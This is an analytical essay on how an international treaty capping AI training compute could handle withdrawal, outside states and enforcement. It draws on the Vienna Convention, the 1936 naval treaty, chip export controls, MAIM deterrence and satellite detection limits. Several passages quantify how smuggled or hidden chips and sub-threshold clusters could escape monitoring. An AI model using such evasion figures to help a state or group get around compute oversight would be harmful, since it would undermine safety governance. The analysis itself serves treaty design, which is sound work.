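Finke includes a withdrawal clause mainly because he assumes that some non-signatory has a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Without such a state, he would leave it out. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the NPT. The naval treaty is a poor example because it had an exit clause and Japan used it.

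If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention presumes that no member may leave on its own. The exceptions are treaties whose parties intended to allow withdrawal and treaties whose nature implies such a right. Even then, a departing state must give at least 12 months' notice. An AI treaty would probably not qualify. According to Helfer, when the UN's International Law Commission was preparing the Convention in 1963, its rapporteur, Humphrey Waldock, listed disarmament treaties among those that should continue indefinitely. The final text contains no such list, and lawyers still disagree about which treaties imply a right to leave.

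A worried member could then turn to Article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances, but the article applies only to changes the parties did not foresee, and the drafters of a training cap would have foreseen an outsider's build-up. A member could argue that it had foreseen some growth but not its speed, though courts have been strict about such arguments.

The International Court of Justice accepts Article 62 only in exceptional circumstances, according to the Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*. In 1997 the court rejected Hungary's attempt to end a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams along the Danube. Hungary had argued, among other things, that environmental knowledge had advanced since the treaty was signed, but the court did not consider this completely unforeseen. Advances in AI would be at least as easy to foresee. Legal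 scholars disagree about whether the article can be used in practice, as Huysmans and Crombez note in *Exit Clauses* (2016).

Article 62 also bars a state from relying on a change that results from its own breach. If the treaty required signatories to stop their companies from selling chips to the outsider and one had failed to do so, the other members could say that it had helped to cause the build-up.

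The procedure could take much longer than any notice period in the table. Under Article 65, a state that invokes Article 62 must notify the other parties and wait at least three months for objections, except in cases of special urgency. If nobody objects, it can leave. If someone does, the parties have 12 months to find a solution, after which any of them can request conciliation. Appointing the five conciliators can take another four months even if everyone meets the deadlines, and their commission then has 12 months to report. That adds up to 28 months from the objection, and the report is not binding.

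China and the United States would not have to follow even this procedure. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, and China joined with a reservation to Article 66, which contains the conciliation rules. If one of them tried to leave an AI treaty under Article 62 and the other objected, the Convention would give them no binding way to settle whether the cap still applied to the state trying to leave.

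## How does monitoring change the notice period and the terms of withdrawal?

Monitoring could make a longer notice period safe, because signatories might learn of an outsider's build-up before construction begins. The discovery delay D in the inequality N ≤ B − D − R would then be negative. Suppose signatories see an outsider order chips six months before it starts building a data centre, and construction takes four months. D is −6, so if restarting takes no time (R = 0), the longest safe notice period is 4 + 6 = 10 months. A signatory that gave notice on the day of the order would be free of the cap on the day the data centre opened.

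The six-month assumption is generous, because a state needs the chips only when the building is nearly ready. Tens of thousands of chips take about six months to arrive. If the state timed delivery to the building's completion, it would order them two months before construction, and the longest safe notice would be six months. Signatories also have to act on the order when they see it. An order for 100,000 chips may come from a cloud company with ordinary customers, but a government that waits for cleared land before giving notice gains nothing from seeing the order.

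### When the early warning fails

The drafters must set the notice period in advance, but nobody can guarantee that monitoring will give early warning. The table compares Finke's four-month notice period with the ten months that monitoring might seem to justify. It assumes a four-month build and no restart time.

| Signatories learn of the build-up | With 4 months' notice, a signatory is free | With 10 months' notice, a signatory is free |
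|---|---|---|
| 6 months before construction | 6 months before the site opens | On the day it opens |
| On the first day of construction | On the day it opens | 6 months after |
| 2 months into construction | 2 months after | 8 months after |
| When the site opens | 4 months after | 10 months after |

An eight-month head start is long enough for an outsider with 100,000 H100-equivalents to complete two training runs of 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic. Monitoring failures are also unlikely to be random, because an outsider that knows signatories watch chip orders can smuggle chips, rent them or seize a foreign company's data centre. Signatories would then get the least warning about the states they most need to watch, so a notice period based on the average warning time would be too long.

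Early warning makes a false alarm less harmful. A state can revoke its notice before it takes effect, so a signatory that gave ten months' notice because of a chip order would have that long to find out that the chips were being used to serve customers. With a short notice period and no monitoring, it might leave the treaty before learning of its mistake.

D also differs between members. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, signatories may, but need not, help each other detect dangerous AI activity in outside states. The draft gives only the United States and China a right to everything the treaty's technical body collects. A small member without satellites might learn of a build-up only when a larger one gave notice. A treaty could require members to share warnings of a build-up, or shorten the notice period once an agreed body confirms that construction has started undetected. Either rule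 would depend on intelligence agencies revealing what they know.

### Leaving without the chips

Article XV of the draft by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months' notice, which is longer than any row of the table would support. But those months are for dismantling the departing member's AI hardware, whereas Finke's four months are a waiting period, after which the member may train whatever it likes.

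The treaty would have no end date, and a member could leave on the same "extraordinary events" grounds as in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). During the notice period, the departing member would have to help the other parties certify that it would be unable to train or deploy AI systems above the treaty's limits after leaving. Under their supervision, it would hand over or permanently disable every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it would still face the countermeasures the treaty authorises against any state trying to build superintelligence.

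The inequality doesn't apply to such a clause, because a member that left without its chips could not race anyone. For the same reason, the clause offers no protection against an outsider that is pulling ahead, so a worried member would have to rely on the coalition to stop the outsider. A member that doubted the coalition could do this would have a strong reason to keep its chips and break the treaty instead.

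Article XV works only if the other members know how many chips the departing state has. The rest of the draft is supposed to provide that count by moving chips into monitored facilities and tracking new ones from the factory. Small errors in the count matter because the draft's cap is low. If a state has a million H100-equivalents and the inventory is 99.9 percent complete, 1,000 are missing, enough to finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the same state would have to hide about 230,000 chips to complete a run of that size in 100 days in 16-bit arithmetic. Inspectors with years of access would probably notice nearly a quarter of the stock missing.

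Other parts of the draft are meant to prepare for a withdrawal long before any member gives notice. The treaty's Executive Council, which starts with the United States and China as its only members, could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no member stockpiles them for use after leaving. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but the whole council would have to consent to sales of chipmaking machines, after weighing the risk that the buyer might withdraw. Scher and colleagues treat the machines more strictly because AI chips typically last only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them long after its owner has left the treaty.

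The drafters acknowledge that they found no close precedent for these exit terms and that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make work. Replying to a critic online, one of them admitted having little confidence in the particular terms and expected a lot of negotiation over them. The terms look least realistic for the United States and China, the two states that matter most. The United States has most of the world's AI compute. If it withdrew, it would have to disable that hardware or place it under control approved by the Executive Council, which includes China.

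### Stronger ways to hold a member's chips

Scher and colleagues describe Article XV as a minimal deterrent and list three stronger options. The first is for the United States and China to install shut-off switches in each other's clusters, so that either could permanently disable the other's chips. The second is for factories to build a lock into every new AI chip, which would keep working only while several states renewed its licence. The third is to put important data centres in other countries, where the host could confiscate or destroy them if their owner left the treaty.

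Expiring licences look safer than a shut-off switch. A government that controls the building can try to block the signal a switch needs, whereas a licence runs out if nothing arrives. A switch also gives each side a way to cripple the other's economy during an unrelated dispute. But licences would cover only chips made after the treaty, so older chips would work without them until they wore out. Both methods depend on locks that a state's own engineers cannot remove, and Scher and colleagues think current technology for controlling chips remotely probably has security holes that owners could exploit.

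Foreign sites need no new technology, but the host country could seize the chips for its own use, and a great power would be reluctant to depend on a smaller country for most of its computing.

All three options would make it harder for a member to leave the treaty and race, but they would also slow a member that left because an outsider was already racing. That member's restart time R would depend on the states it had just left. The drafters could make an exception for a member responding to a confirmed build-up, but other members would have to agree that the build-up was real.

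### The outsider that used to be a member

Signatories know more about a state that leaves the treaty with its chips than about any other outsider. They have its inventory, the layout of its data centres and perhaps the names of its leading researchers. It is also likely to be the best-equipped outsider. Its sites are already running, so the build time B is zero and the other states' only warning is the notice of withdrawal.

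North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It first gave notice in 1993, after international inspectors received intelligence about undeclared plutonium production and asked for a special inspection. After it suspended the notice, inspectors monitored about 8,000 spent fuel rods at its Yongbyon reactor under a 1994 agreement with the United States. The rods held enough plutonium for several bombs. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of December 2002. According to Finke, it revived the notice ten days later, blaming American hostility and a resolution by the inspectors' agency.

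The other members therefore knew how much material North Korea had and where it was. They also had almost four years of warning before its first nuclear test. The knowledge did not stop the programme. MIRI presents the sanctions on North Korea as a good example of how to deal with a state that defies a ban, but concedes in the notes to its draft treaty that they were not enough to make North Korea stop. The draft cites the UN Security Council's 2006 sanctions more narrowly, as a precedent for acting against a state that has already left.

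A former signatory to an AI treaty could move much faster, because its chips can train a model without further processing. The chip inventory would also go out of date more quickly if the state could make its own chips. At Huawei's estimated 2026 output, China would add about 230,000 H100-equivalents in a little over three months, enough uncounted chips for a 100-day run at 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. For a state with no chip factories, the inventory would remain a useful upper estimate for longer, provided that smuggling stayed small.

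### Could monitoring justify a treaty with no exit?

Some of these problems would disappear if members had no right to leave. Finke would deny them that right if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI, but he recognises that a state is more likely to break a treaty that leaves it too little control over its own decisions.

Monitoring alone could not show that no outsider has a realistic chance. Perhaps a million H100-equivalents worldwide remain untraced, more than four times the number needed for a 100-day training run of 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. Intelligence agencies may be able to trace more of them, and they might reach a confident answer about a small country with a few known data centres and no chip industry. To reach one about all outsiders together, they would also need years of export controls, so that the untraced chips could wear out without being replaced.

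Even a correct finding that outsiders lack the chips for a given capability would go out of date. If the compute needed for that capability keeps falling threefold each year, a result that takes 230,000 chips today would take about 950 in five years. Signatories might establish that no outsider had 230,000 chips when the treaty began, but 950 is far fewer than satellites can reliably find. The required number would fall more slowly if members stopped publishing research on efficient training, though outsiders could continue the research themselves.

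States may more easily accept a treaty they cannot leave if it has a fixed term. Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap. If members could not agree on those conditions by the end, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it lapse. He still lets members withdraw at four months' notice, because he assumes that a capable state exists outside the treaty. With a term that short, members might instead accept a narrower right, such as permission to exceed the cap if a state outside the treaty does.

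### The naval treaty that let its members match an outsider

Britain, France and the United States chose such a right in the 1936 *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (the Second London Naval Treaty). The treaty was to last until the end of 1942 and had no withdrawal clause, but members could suspend their obligations in wartime or exceed the limits under "escalator" clauses. Under Article 29, none of the treaty's provisions was to be a precedent for future treaties, but they are the closest precedent for a training cap that changes in response to outsiders.

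The treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. Members had to send each other the details of each planned warship at least four months before laying its keel. They therefore knew far more about one another's shipbuilding than about that of Japan, which had walked out of the negotiations and about which they knew very little.

The gun limit would rise automatically to 16 inches if any party to the old Washington treaty had not accepted 14 inches by 1 April 1937. Japan's reply would show whether this condition had been met, so no intelligence was needed. According to a telegram published by the State Department, Britain planned to urge Japan to accept the limit and avoid forcing others to use the escalator clause, because it feared that the whole treaty system would collapse. The foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told the House of Commons that Japan had refused on 27 March,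 as recorded in Hansard (1937), the record of British parliamentary debates.

Article 25 covered ships of states outside the treaty and was harder to use. If such a state authorised, built or acquired a ship above the limits, each member could exceed them as far as its own security required. It first had to tell the other members exactly what it intended and why. The members then consulted to keep the departures as small as possible. Three months after the first such notice, every member could exceed the limits unless they had agreed otherwise.

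#### How the members used the clause in 1938

In 1936, naval attachés in Tokyo already expected Japan to build at least one battleship of up to 50,000 tons, according to another State Department telegram. The Japanese navy meant to keep its plans secret. By early 1938, Eden was describing "persistent and cumulative reports" of ships above the limit, according to Hansard (1938). On 5 February, the three governments asked Japan for assurances that the reports were false. Britain wanted an answer by 20 February and warned that without one, it would have to assume Japan was exceeding the limits, according to the Manawatu Standard's *TEXT OF NOTES* (1938).

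Hansard records that Japan refused on 12 February to give the information or to discuss future limits. On 1 March, British officials told their French and American counterparts that the Japanese ambassador had asked in confidence what assurances would be enough. Britain had suggested that Japan state that it was not building or planning ships above the treaty limit, give figures for its largest ships and guns, and warn of any change. Johnson, the American chargé in London, reported that the British were not hopeful. The French representative said at the same meeting that his government had been unable to confirm that Japan was building anything above the limit, and he warned of the consequences of the first departure from the treaty.

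The United States had the same problem. Hull (1938), the American secretary of state, wrote on 8 March that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a Japanese ship above the limits. He saw this as a serious objection to using Article 25, which required such a ship. He preferred Article 26, on other changes of circumstances, although its wording released members only from their annual building programmes, not from the limits on size. A few days later, Hull gave way and proposed the justification that Japan's refusal left the members no choice but to accept the reports.

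Britain and the United States invoked Article 25 in notes published on 1 April. Britain considered the reports substantially correct because Japan had not denied them. The Waikato Times article *NAVY STRENGTH* reported that France would not use the clause unless another European power exceeded 35,000 tons. It also quoted Japanese naval circles as saying that a weaker navy needed secrecy, and that Japan would have to build bigger ships if the others did.

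The members argued for the next three months. The United States wanted no new limit. France feared that this would set off a building race in Europe, and Britain argued that even a high limit was better than none, according to Kennedy, the American ambassador in London. In May, Hull offered 45,000 tons as the lowest figure he could accept, then told the British to choose between that and complete freedom for each power. The three governments signed a protocol for 45,000 tons on 30 June. Britain, which had wanted a lower limit, announced that it would stay at 40,000 for the time being, according to Hansard.

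The clause kept the treaty alive. The members continued to exchange their building plans, and Italy, which had not signed in 1936, joined the new limit in December 1938, according to the British record of the *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938). But the members set the new limit by bargaining, without knowing the size of the Japanese ships, and it was far too low to match them. The members also acted late, since Japan had laid the keel of its first giant battleship, the Yamato, in November 1937, three months before they asked for assurances.

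The process took 145 days, or nearly five months, from the request for assurances to the new limit. The delay did little harm because the Yamato took four years to build. Colossus 1, however, went from an empty factory to 100,000 H100-equivalents in about four months.

### Raising a training cap

An escalator clause in an AI treaty would have a clear advantage over withdrawal, because members could respond to an outsider while inspectors stayed in their data centres and the inventory remained up to date. They could also raise the cap by a limited amount, whereas a member that withdrew would have no cap.

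The trigger would have to be an outsider's computing capacity, because satellites cannot show whether chips are training a model above the cap. Suppose signatories find a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. It could perform about 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days using 8-bit arithmetic, and signatories could raise the cap to that level. If their estimate of the site's capacity were off by up to a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the true figure would lie between about 6 × 10^26 and 1.2 × 10^27. That estimate would be accurate enough to be useful, but it would leave out any sites they had not found.

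Signatories could choose how quickly the treaty lets them respond. With a three-month consultation like the one in 1936, they would have to discover a four-month build within its first month to respond before it was finished. An automatic increase in the cap, like the one for gun calibres, would avoid the wait. But a mistaken estimate could then raise the cap, and lowering it again would not undo any training that members had done in the meantime.

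Whether members should want such a clause depends on why they have a cap. If the cap is mainly meant to keep them level with each other, matching an outsider preserves the balance. If they think training above the cap could cause a catastrophe, an outsider exceeding it is a poor reason for several more states to take the same risk. The MIRI draft reflects the second view. Its Executive Council could raise the cap by consensus. When waiting would endanger security, its technical body could change the thresholds immediately, for 30 days unless the council objected. MIRI mentions developments in non-signatories as a possible reason for such changes, but the draft's main response to an outsider exceeding the cap is to stop the outsider.

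### Can better information make members leave sooner?

All these designs assume that signatories benefit from knowing more about outsiders, but a well-known model of AI races suggests that they may not. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

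How much a team cuts safety depends on what information the teams have and on the team's enmity, e, which measures how much it minds a rival winning safely. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. The table gives the solution for n teams whose capabilities range from 0 to μ, where c is the winner's capability and Δ is its lead over the next team. The last column is calculated for two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2.

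| What each team knows | Winner's safety, up to a maximum of 1 | Average risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | μ / (n × e) | 0% |
| Only its own capability | c / (1 + e × (n − 1)) | 33% |
| Every team's capability | Δ / e | 42% |

In this example, more information raises the risk because a team that knows the race is close cuts safety to win. If a training cap is a form of safety, a signatory that sees an outsider catching up has a similar reason to leave the treaty.

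The result is weaker when applied to a treaty, because most of the increase in risk comes from teams learning their own capability, which signatories already know. Monitoring would move signatories from the second row (knowing only their own capability) to the third (knowing everyone's), which does not always raise the risk. With e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk falls from 78 percent in the second row to 67 percent in the third.

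The averages also don't show the effect of a large lead. In the last row, a leader whose advantage is at least as large as e can choose full safety and still win. Good monitoring would therefore reassure signatories that are far ahead but alarm those that are barely ahead. Export controls that keep outsiders short of chips would make large leads more common, so monitoring is safer with them than without them.

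The model also leaves out much of what a treaty is for. The teams choose their safety levels once and simultaneously, cannot make binding agreements, and cannot use what they learn to stop a rival. The model also treats enmity as fixed, although governments can change how much they fear each other. Leaving that fear unchanged is dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites the model, warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

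In the model, a team that knows nothing about its rivals expects them to be average. In 1938, Britain and the United States instead took Japan's silence as proof that the worst reports were true. They were right about Japan, but a signatory that applied the same rule to every secretive state could withdraw from an AI treaty because of a data centre that did not exist.

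## Can a warning be turned into prevention?

Withdrawing from the treaty lets a signatory race an outsider but does not stop the outsider. The measures that might stop it require different kinds of information. An export office can block a shipment if it knows who the real buyer is, whereas a government considering an attack has to know where the chips are and what their owner is doing with them. The table lists the main measures from mildest to most severe.

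| Measure | What monitoring must supply | How soon | Against a state with few chips | Against a state with many chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing chips and chipmaking machines | Sales counts and the final buyer | Before delivery | Strong under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, weak under 10^24 | Slows growth only |
| Closing cloud access | The customer's identity and total use | Before the run ends | Strong if signatories host the cloud | Little effect |
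| Barring help from citizens | Who the researchers are and where they work | Before they leave | Useful | Useful if it lacks its own researchers |
| Offering supervised compute | A chip count, taken with the state's consent | No deadline | Attractive | Less attractive |
| Sanctions | Evidence that other governments accept | Years before the run | Depends on its trade | Usually too slow |
| Force | A location and proof of purpose | Before the run ends | Possible if the site is large enough to find | Risk of war, and surviving chips may be enough |

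A signatory can refuse a sale on mere suspicion. The later measures need better evidence and leave less time to collect it.

### Refusing chips and chipmaking machines

MIRI's plan starts by keeping hardware away from non-signatories. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion document from If Anyone Builds It, sets a presumption of denial for sales of AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-signatories. Members would also need authorisation to sell them any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, which includes most phone and laptop processors.

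If a state already has many chips, the signatories have to wait for them to wear out. Suppose it has a million H100-equivalents and a fifth of the remaining chips fail each year. After six years it would still have about 262,000, enough for a 100-day run at 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. If its researchers also cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, the stock's effective compute would grow 2.4-fold annually even as the number of chips fell. Denying such a state new chips would achieve little unless its research slowed down too.

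### The record of American export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls have probably helped keep China far behind, because only about a tenth of the AI compute sold since then has gone there. But they have not kept China below any of the proposed caps. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, nearly three times what a 100-day run at 10^27 FLOP requires.

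*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At Colossus 1's ratio of power to compute, that is more than a million H100-equivalents. This may be higher than the earlier estimate, although the two may not cover the same period.

Nvidia was slow to acknowledge that its chips were being smuggled. Smugglers had been working on a large scale since at least 2024, but in May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

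For four years, Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 treats remote access to powerful AI chips as an export, so Chinese companies now need a licence to rent large blocks of them. Cloud providers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). In the 90 days between those dates, a customer with 130,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic.

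Closing the cloud also makes monitoring harder. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may move training to China and continue to run finished models abroad. Signatories would then know less about that training, because they cannot inspect a data centre inside a non-signatory.

Enforcement competes with trade and diplomacy. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule. The rule also requires licences for chip sales to five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The Trump administration was divided over such sales and announced the rule in the week of the president's visit to China (Hindustan Times, *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*, 2026). House Democrats have asked for records on the Megaspeed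 case, and lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled it (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026).

A treaty could do better than this if China signed it. The two largest chip powers would then be enforcing the same rules, and few of the states still outside it would have China's money or chip industry. But even a tiny fraction of the American leak would be enough for a training run above MIRI's cap.

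### Researchers and supervised compute

To enforce MIRI's ban on helping outsiders, signatories would need to know who is able to help. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named by six leading AI developers and estimated that top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. Governments could probably keep track of that many people's jobs. But they would have to act before a researcher left, because nobody can take back what that person knows.

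Paying researchers to stay may work better than punishing them for leaving. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so they would not sell their skills elsewhere. MIRI wants to fund similar posts for former AI developers, which would also make it more expensive for outsiders to hire them. This could help even against a state with many chips, if foreign companies built its data centres and it has few experts of its own.

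MIRI would also reward states for joining. Members could keep using AI chips under supervision, and poorer ones would get technical help and access to the coalition's clusters. Scher and colleagues compare this to nuclear safeguards, which let states have nuclear material and facilities if inspectors can confirm that they are used peacefully. The signatories would benefit greatly, since a state that joins has to declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents.

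Offering compute to states that join would give a state with few chips computing power that it could not otherwise buy. The offer is much weaker for a state with many chips, because it would have to accept inspectors in data centres that it already runs freely. The coalition would be safer lending compute remotely than shipping chips to new members, because a government can seize hardware on its own territory.

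### Sanctions

Sanctions require evidence that persuades the target's trading partners, but not an exact location. MIRI suggests banning imports of AI services from non-signatories, partly to stop companies there from undercutting competitors that pay for safety and monitoring. Broader trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans could follow.

Iran is a more encouraging precedent than North Korea. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme in December 2006, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on the programme in return for most of the sanctions being lifted. But that took almost nine years, far longer than a large training run. Sanctions are therefore more useful as a standing threat to a state that has not yet built anything. The Security Council may also be unable to act, since any of its five permanent members could veto sanctions on itself or an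 ally.

### Who would do the watching?

Article X of the MIRI draft encourages members to watch non-signatories but does not oblige them to. Scher and colleagues think an obligation is unnecessary because superintelligence would threaten every member, so each already has a strong reason to watch. They add that giving the treaty's technical body its own intelligence service would be unprecedented.

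Treaty members can share a strong interest in monitoring outsiders and still disagree about who should pay for it. Suppose monitoring all outsiders costs $1 billion a year, and the information is worth $2 billion each to the United States and China and $20 million to each of 50 smaller members, for a total of $5 billion. Either large state would pay the whole cost if it had to, but would prefer that the other pay, and none of the smaller states would pay for it alone.

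The United States and China would probably both watch any major outsider, because neither would trust the other's reports. The draft gives each its own verification effort. A government is more likely to neglect a target that seems unimportant or where it has other interests. For example, it might see a close ally building a large data centre and prefer not to tell the other members.

MIRI recognises that monitoring costs could discourage small countries from joining, especially early on, when there are many outsiders and few members to share the work. It expects the major economies to pay most of the cost at first. The companion draft would fund the treaty's agency through contributions based on the UN scale, and some of that money could buy commercial satellite images for all members. A shared catalogue like Epoch AI's would be a useful baseline, but it would be of little help in finding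 hidden sites.

The draft treaty requires members to offer asylum to people who provide credible evidence of violations or of other activities that seriously risk human extinction, which could include a non-member's forbidden training run. An engineer inside the project can explain what the chips are for, which satellites cannot show. But signatories cannot count on one coming forward in time.

### Protective actions

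Article XII allows "protective actions" if there is credible evidence that any state, treaty member or not, is developing superintelligence or is about to. These range from cyber operations to military attacks on AI hardware. Members should try sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council first, unless there is no time. Any action must be necessary and proportionate, and must limit harm to civilians where practical. The acting state must publish its purpose and the conditions for ending the action, and may not annex territory or overthrow a government.

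Scher and colleagues argue that governments would consider such measures whatever the treaty said, and that stating the rules openly makes the threat clearer and easier to restrain. The Executive Council would review each action, but only after it had begun. Until the council grew beyond the United States and China, only the attacker and one other state would review an attack by either country. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes a 15-member council that decides by majority, which would make the review more independent.

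The evidence requirement is hard to meet from outside. The companion draft tries to make it easier by assuming that any unauthorised development above its training limits has that aim. Signatories would then only have to prove the size of a run, but satellites cannot show that either. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the assumption would also cover a company training an ordinary chatbot.

The legal basis is weak too. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments and lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but treating a data centre under construction as one would stretch even that reading. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Under Article 103, the Charter prevails over any other treaty, so the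 signatories cannot make an unlawful attack lawful by agreeing among themselves.

Members would promise not to treat protective actions as aggression or retaliate against them, but the target and its allies outside the treaty would have made no such promise. Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the American-led bombing of Iraq in 1998 as precedents for such actions. Neither country had nuclear weapons, while North Korea, which has them, has faced sanctions instead.

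### Can the threat of sabotage deter an outsider?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They would start with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and use physical attacks only as a last resort. If the threat alone deterred the state, no attack would be needed. MAIM does not require a treaty, so rivals could threaten a state outside one without its consent.

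The argument is partly a forecast. As Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, summarises it, great powers would fear for their survival if a rival alone developed superintelligence, and would therefore stop it by force. Whether the rival gives up beforehand depends on how likely it thinks an attack is, both if it goes ahead and if it holds back. A simple condition, which does not come from the proposal, expresses this:

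(p − f) × L > G

G is what the state expects to gain from a forbidden run, and L is what it would lose in an attack. The chance of an attack is p if it carries out the run and f if it does not. With p = 0.6 and f = 0.1, L has to be more than twice G to deter the state. If poor monitoring raises f to 0.4, L has to be more than five times G, because holding back offers little protection. A government that expects superintelligence to bring it world dominance will also set G very high.

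Several critics doubt that p would be high enough. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than the proposal allows. Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* questions the common assumption that great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival crossed it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. AI capabilities improve gradually, and no single event marks the moment to respond.

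In *Refining MAIM*, MIRI makes similar criticisms and also doubts that sabotage could stop a rival's progress. Yet its later treaty draft calls deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". These positions are compatible for members, because the treaty gives them a numerical red line and inspectors to check compliance. The red line is equally clear for non-signatories, but nobody can check whether they have crossed it, so much of MIRI's criticism still applies.

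#### How much would an attack delay?

A simulation published in 2026 estimated how long attacks on compute would delay American or Chinese progress towards superintelligence. Even extensive attacks caused a delay of only about one to five years, and attacks in the final year of development caused a delay of no more than three. The attacker would have to disable several dozen sites, and the attacked state could recover much of the lost time by giving its surviving chips to its leading developer. The simulation assumed that the attacked state would keep racing. It also covered only the loss of compute, so attacks that also disrupted research might cause a longer delay.

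Preventing a run above a fixed cap could be even harder. A state with 1.8 million H100-equivalents would have roughly China's total, if the earlier estimate excludes smuggled chips. If it lost 90 percent of them, the remaining 180,000 could finish a 10^27 FLOP run in 64 days using 8-bit arithmetic, or a 10^24 FLOP run in about an hour and a half.

A single attack might stop a small outsider with one known data centre and no chip industry for years, because it could not replace what it lost if export controls held. Force is therefore most effective against the states that export controls already hurt most. It is a poor substitute for persuading a state with many chips to join the treaty.

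#### Escalation and mistaken attacks

An attack on a nuclear power could lead to a much larger war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes it as hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". The paper suggests this could change if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. Governments might then accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, but an attack at that stage might come too late.

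*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival gained an insurmountable lead. They expect states to threaten sabotage anyway and want to add measures that make those threats more stable. This is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that states would otherwise leave each other alone, but it doesn't solve the problem of detection. A state that acts on bad information can start a war even if it has announced its red lines.

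The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 partly over weapons stockpiles that inspectors later concluded did not exist. Signatories could easily make a similar mistake about data centres. If two rounds of screening leave one to three false alarms for every real case, at least half of the suspected sites are ordinary data centres. Signatories could reduce this risk by first asking for an explanation, and Article X lets the Executive Council request information from non-members. An innocent non-member could invite inspectors, as Taiwan does for its nuclear facilities. But it might refuse in order to protect military or commercial secrets, and the chips would keep running while the signatories decided what the refusal meant.

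## What would remain unseen even with good monitoring?

Signatories can wrongly suspect a data centre they know about, but they can also miss a real project entirely. The easiest to miss is one below the satellites' detection limit of about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

### The largest run that satellites would miss

A cluster just under that limit would complete about 10^26 FLOP in 116 days using 8-bit arithmetic. That is a tenth of the highest proposed caps and a hundred times the cap MIRI proposed.

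| Training cap | Time for 10,000 H100-equivalents to reach it | Cluster that reaches it in 116 days | Could satellites find that cluster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 days | 100 H100-equivalents | No |
| 10^25 FLOP | 12 days | 1,000 H100-equivalents | Probably not |
| 10^27 FLOP | 3.2 years | 100,000 H100-equivalents | Yes, unless the owner hides it well |

Satellites alone could therefore support a cap of 10^27 FLOP but not one of 10^24 or 10^25, which an outsider could exceed within two weeks on a cluster that nobody can reliably detect. To give MIRI's cap the same three-year margin, signatories would have to find clusters of ten H100-equivalents. Intelligence agencies may well be able to find clusters smaller than the published detection limit, but ten H100-equivalents is a thousandth of that limit.

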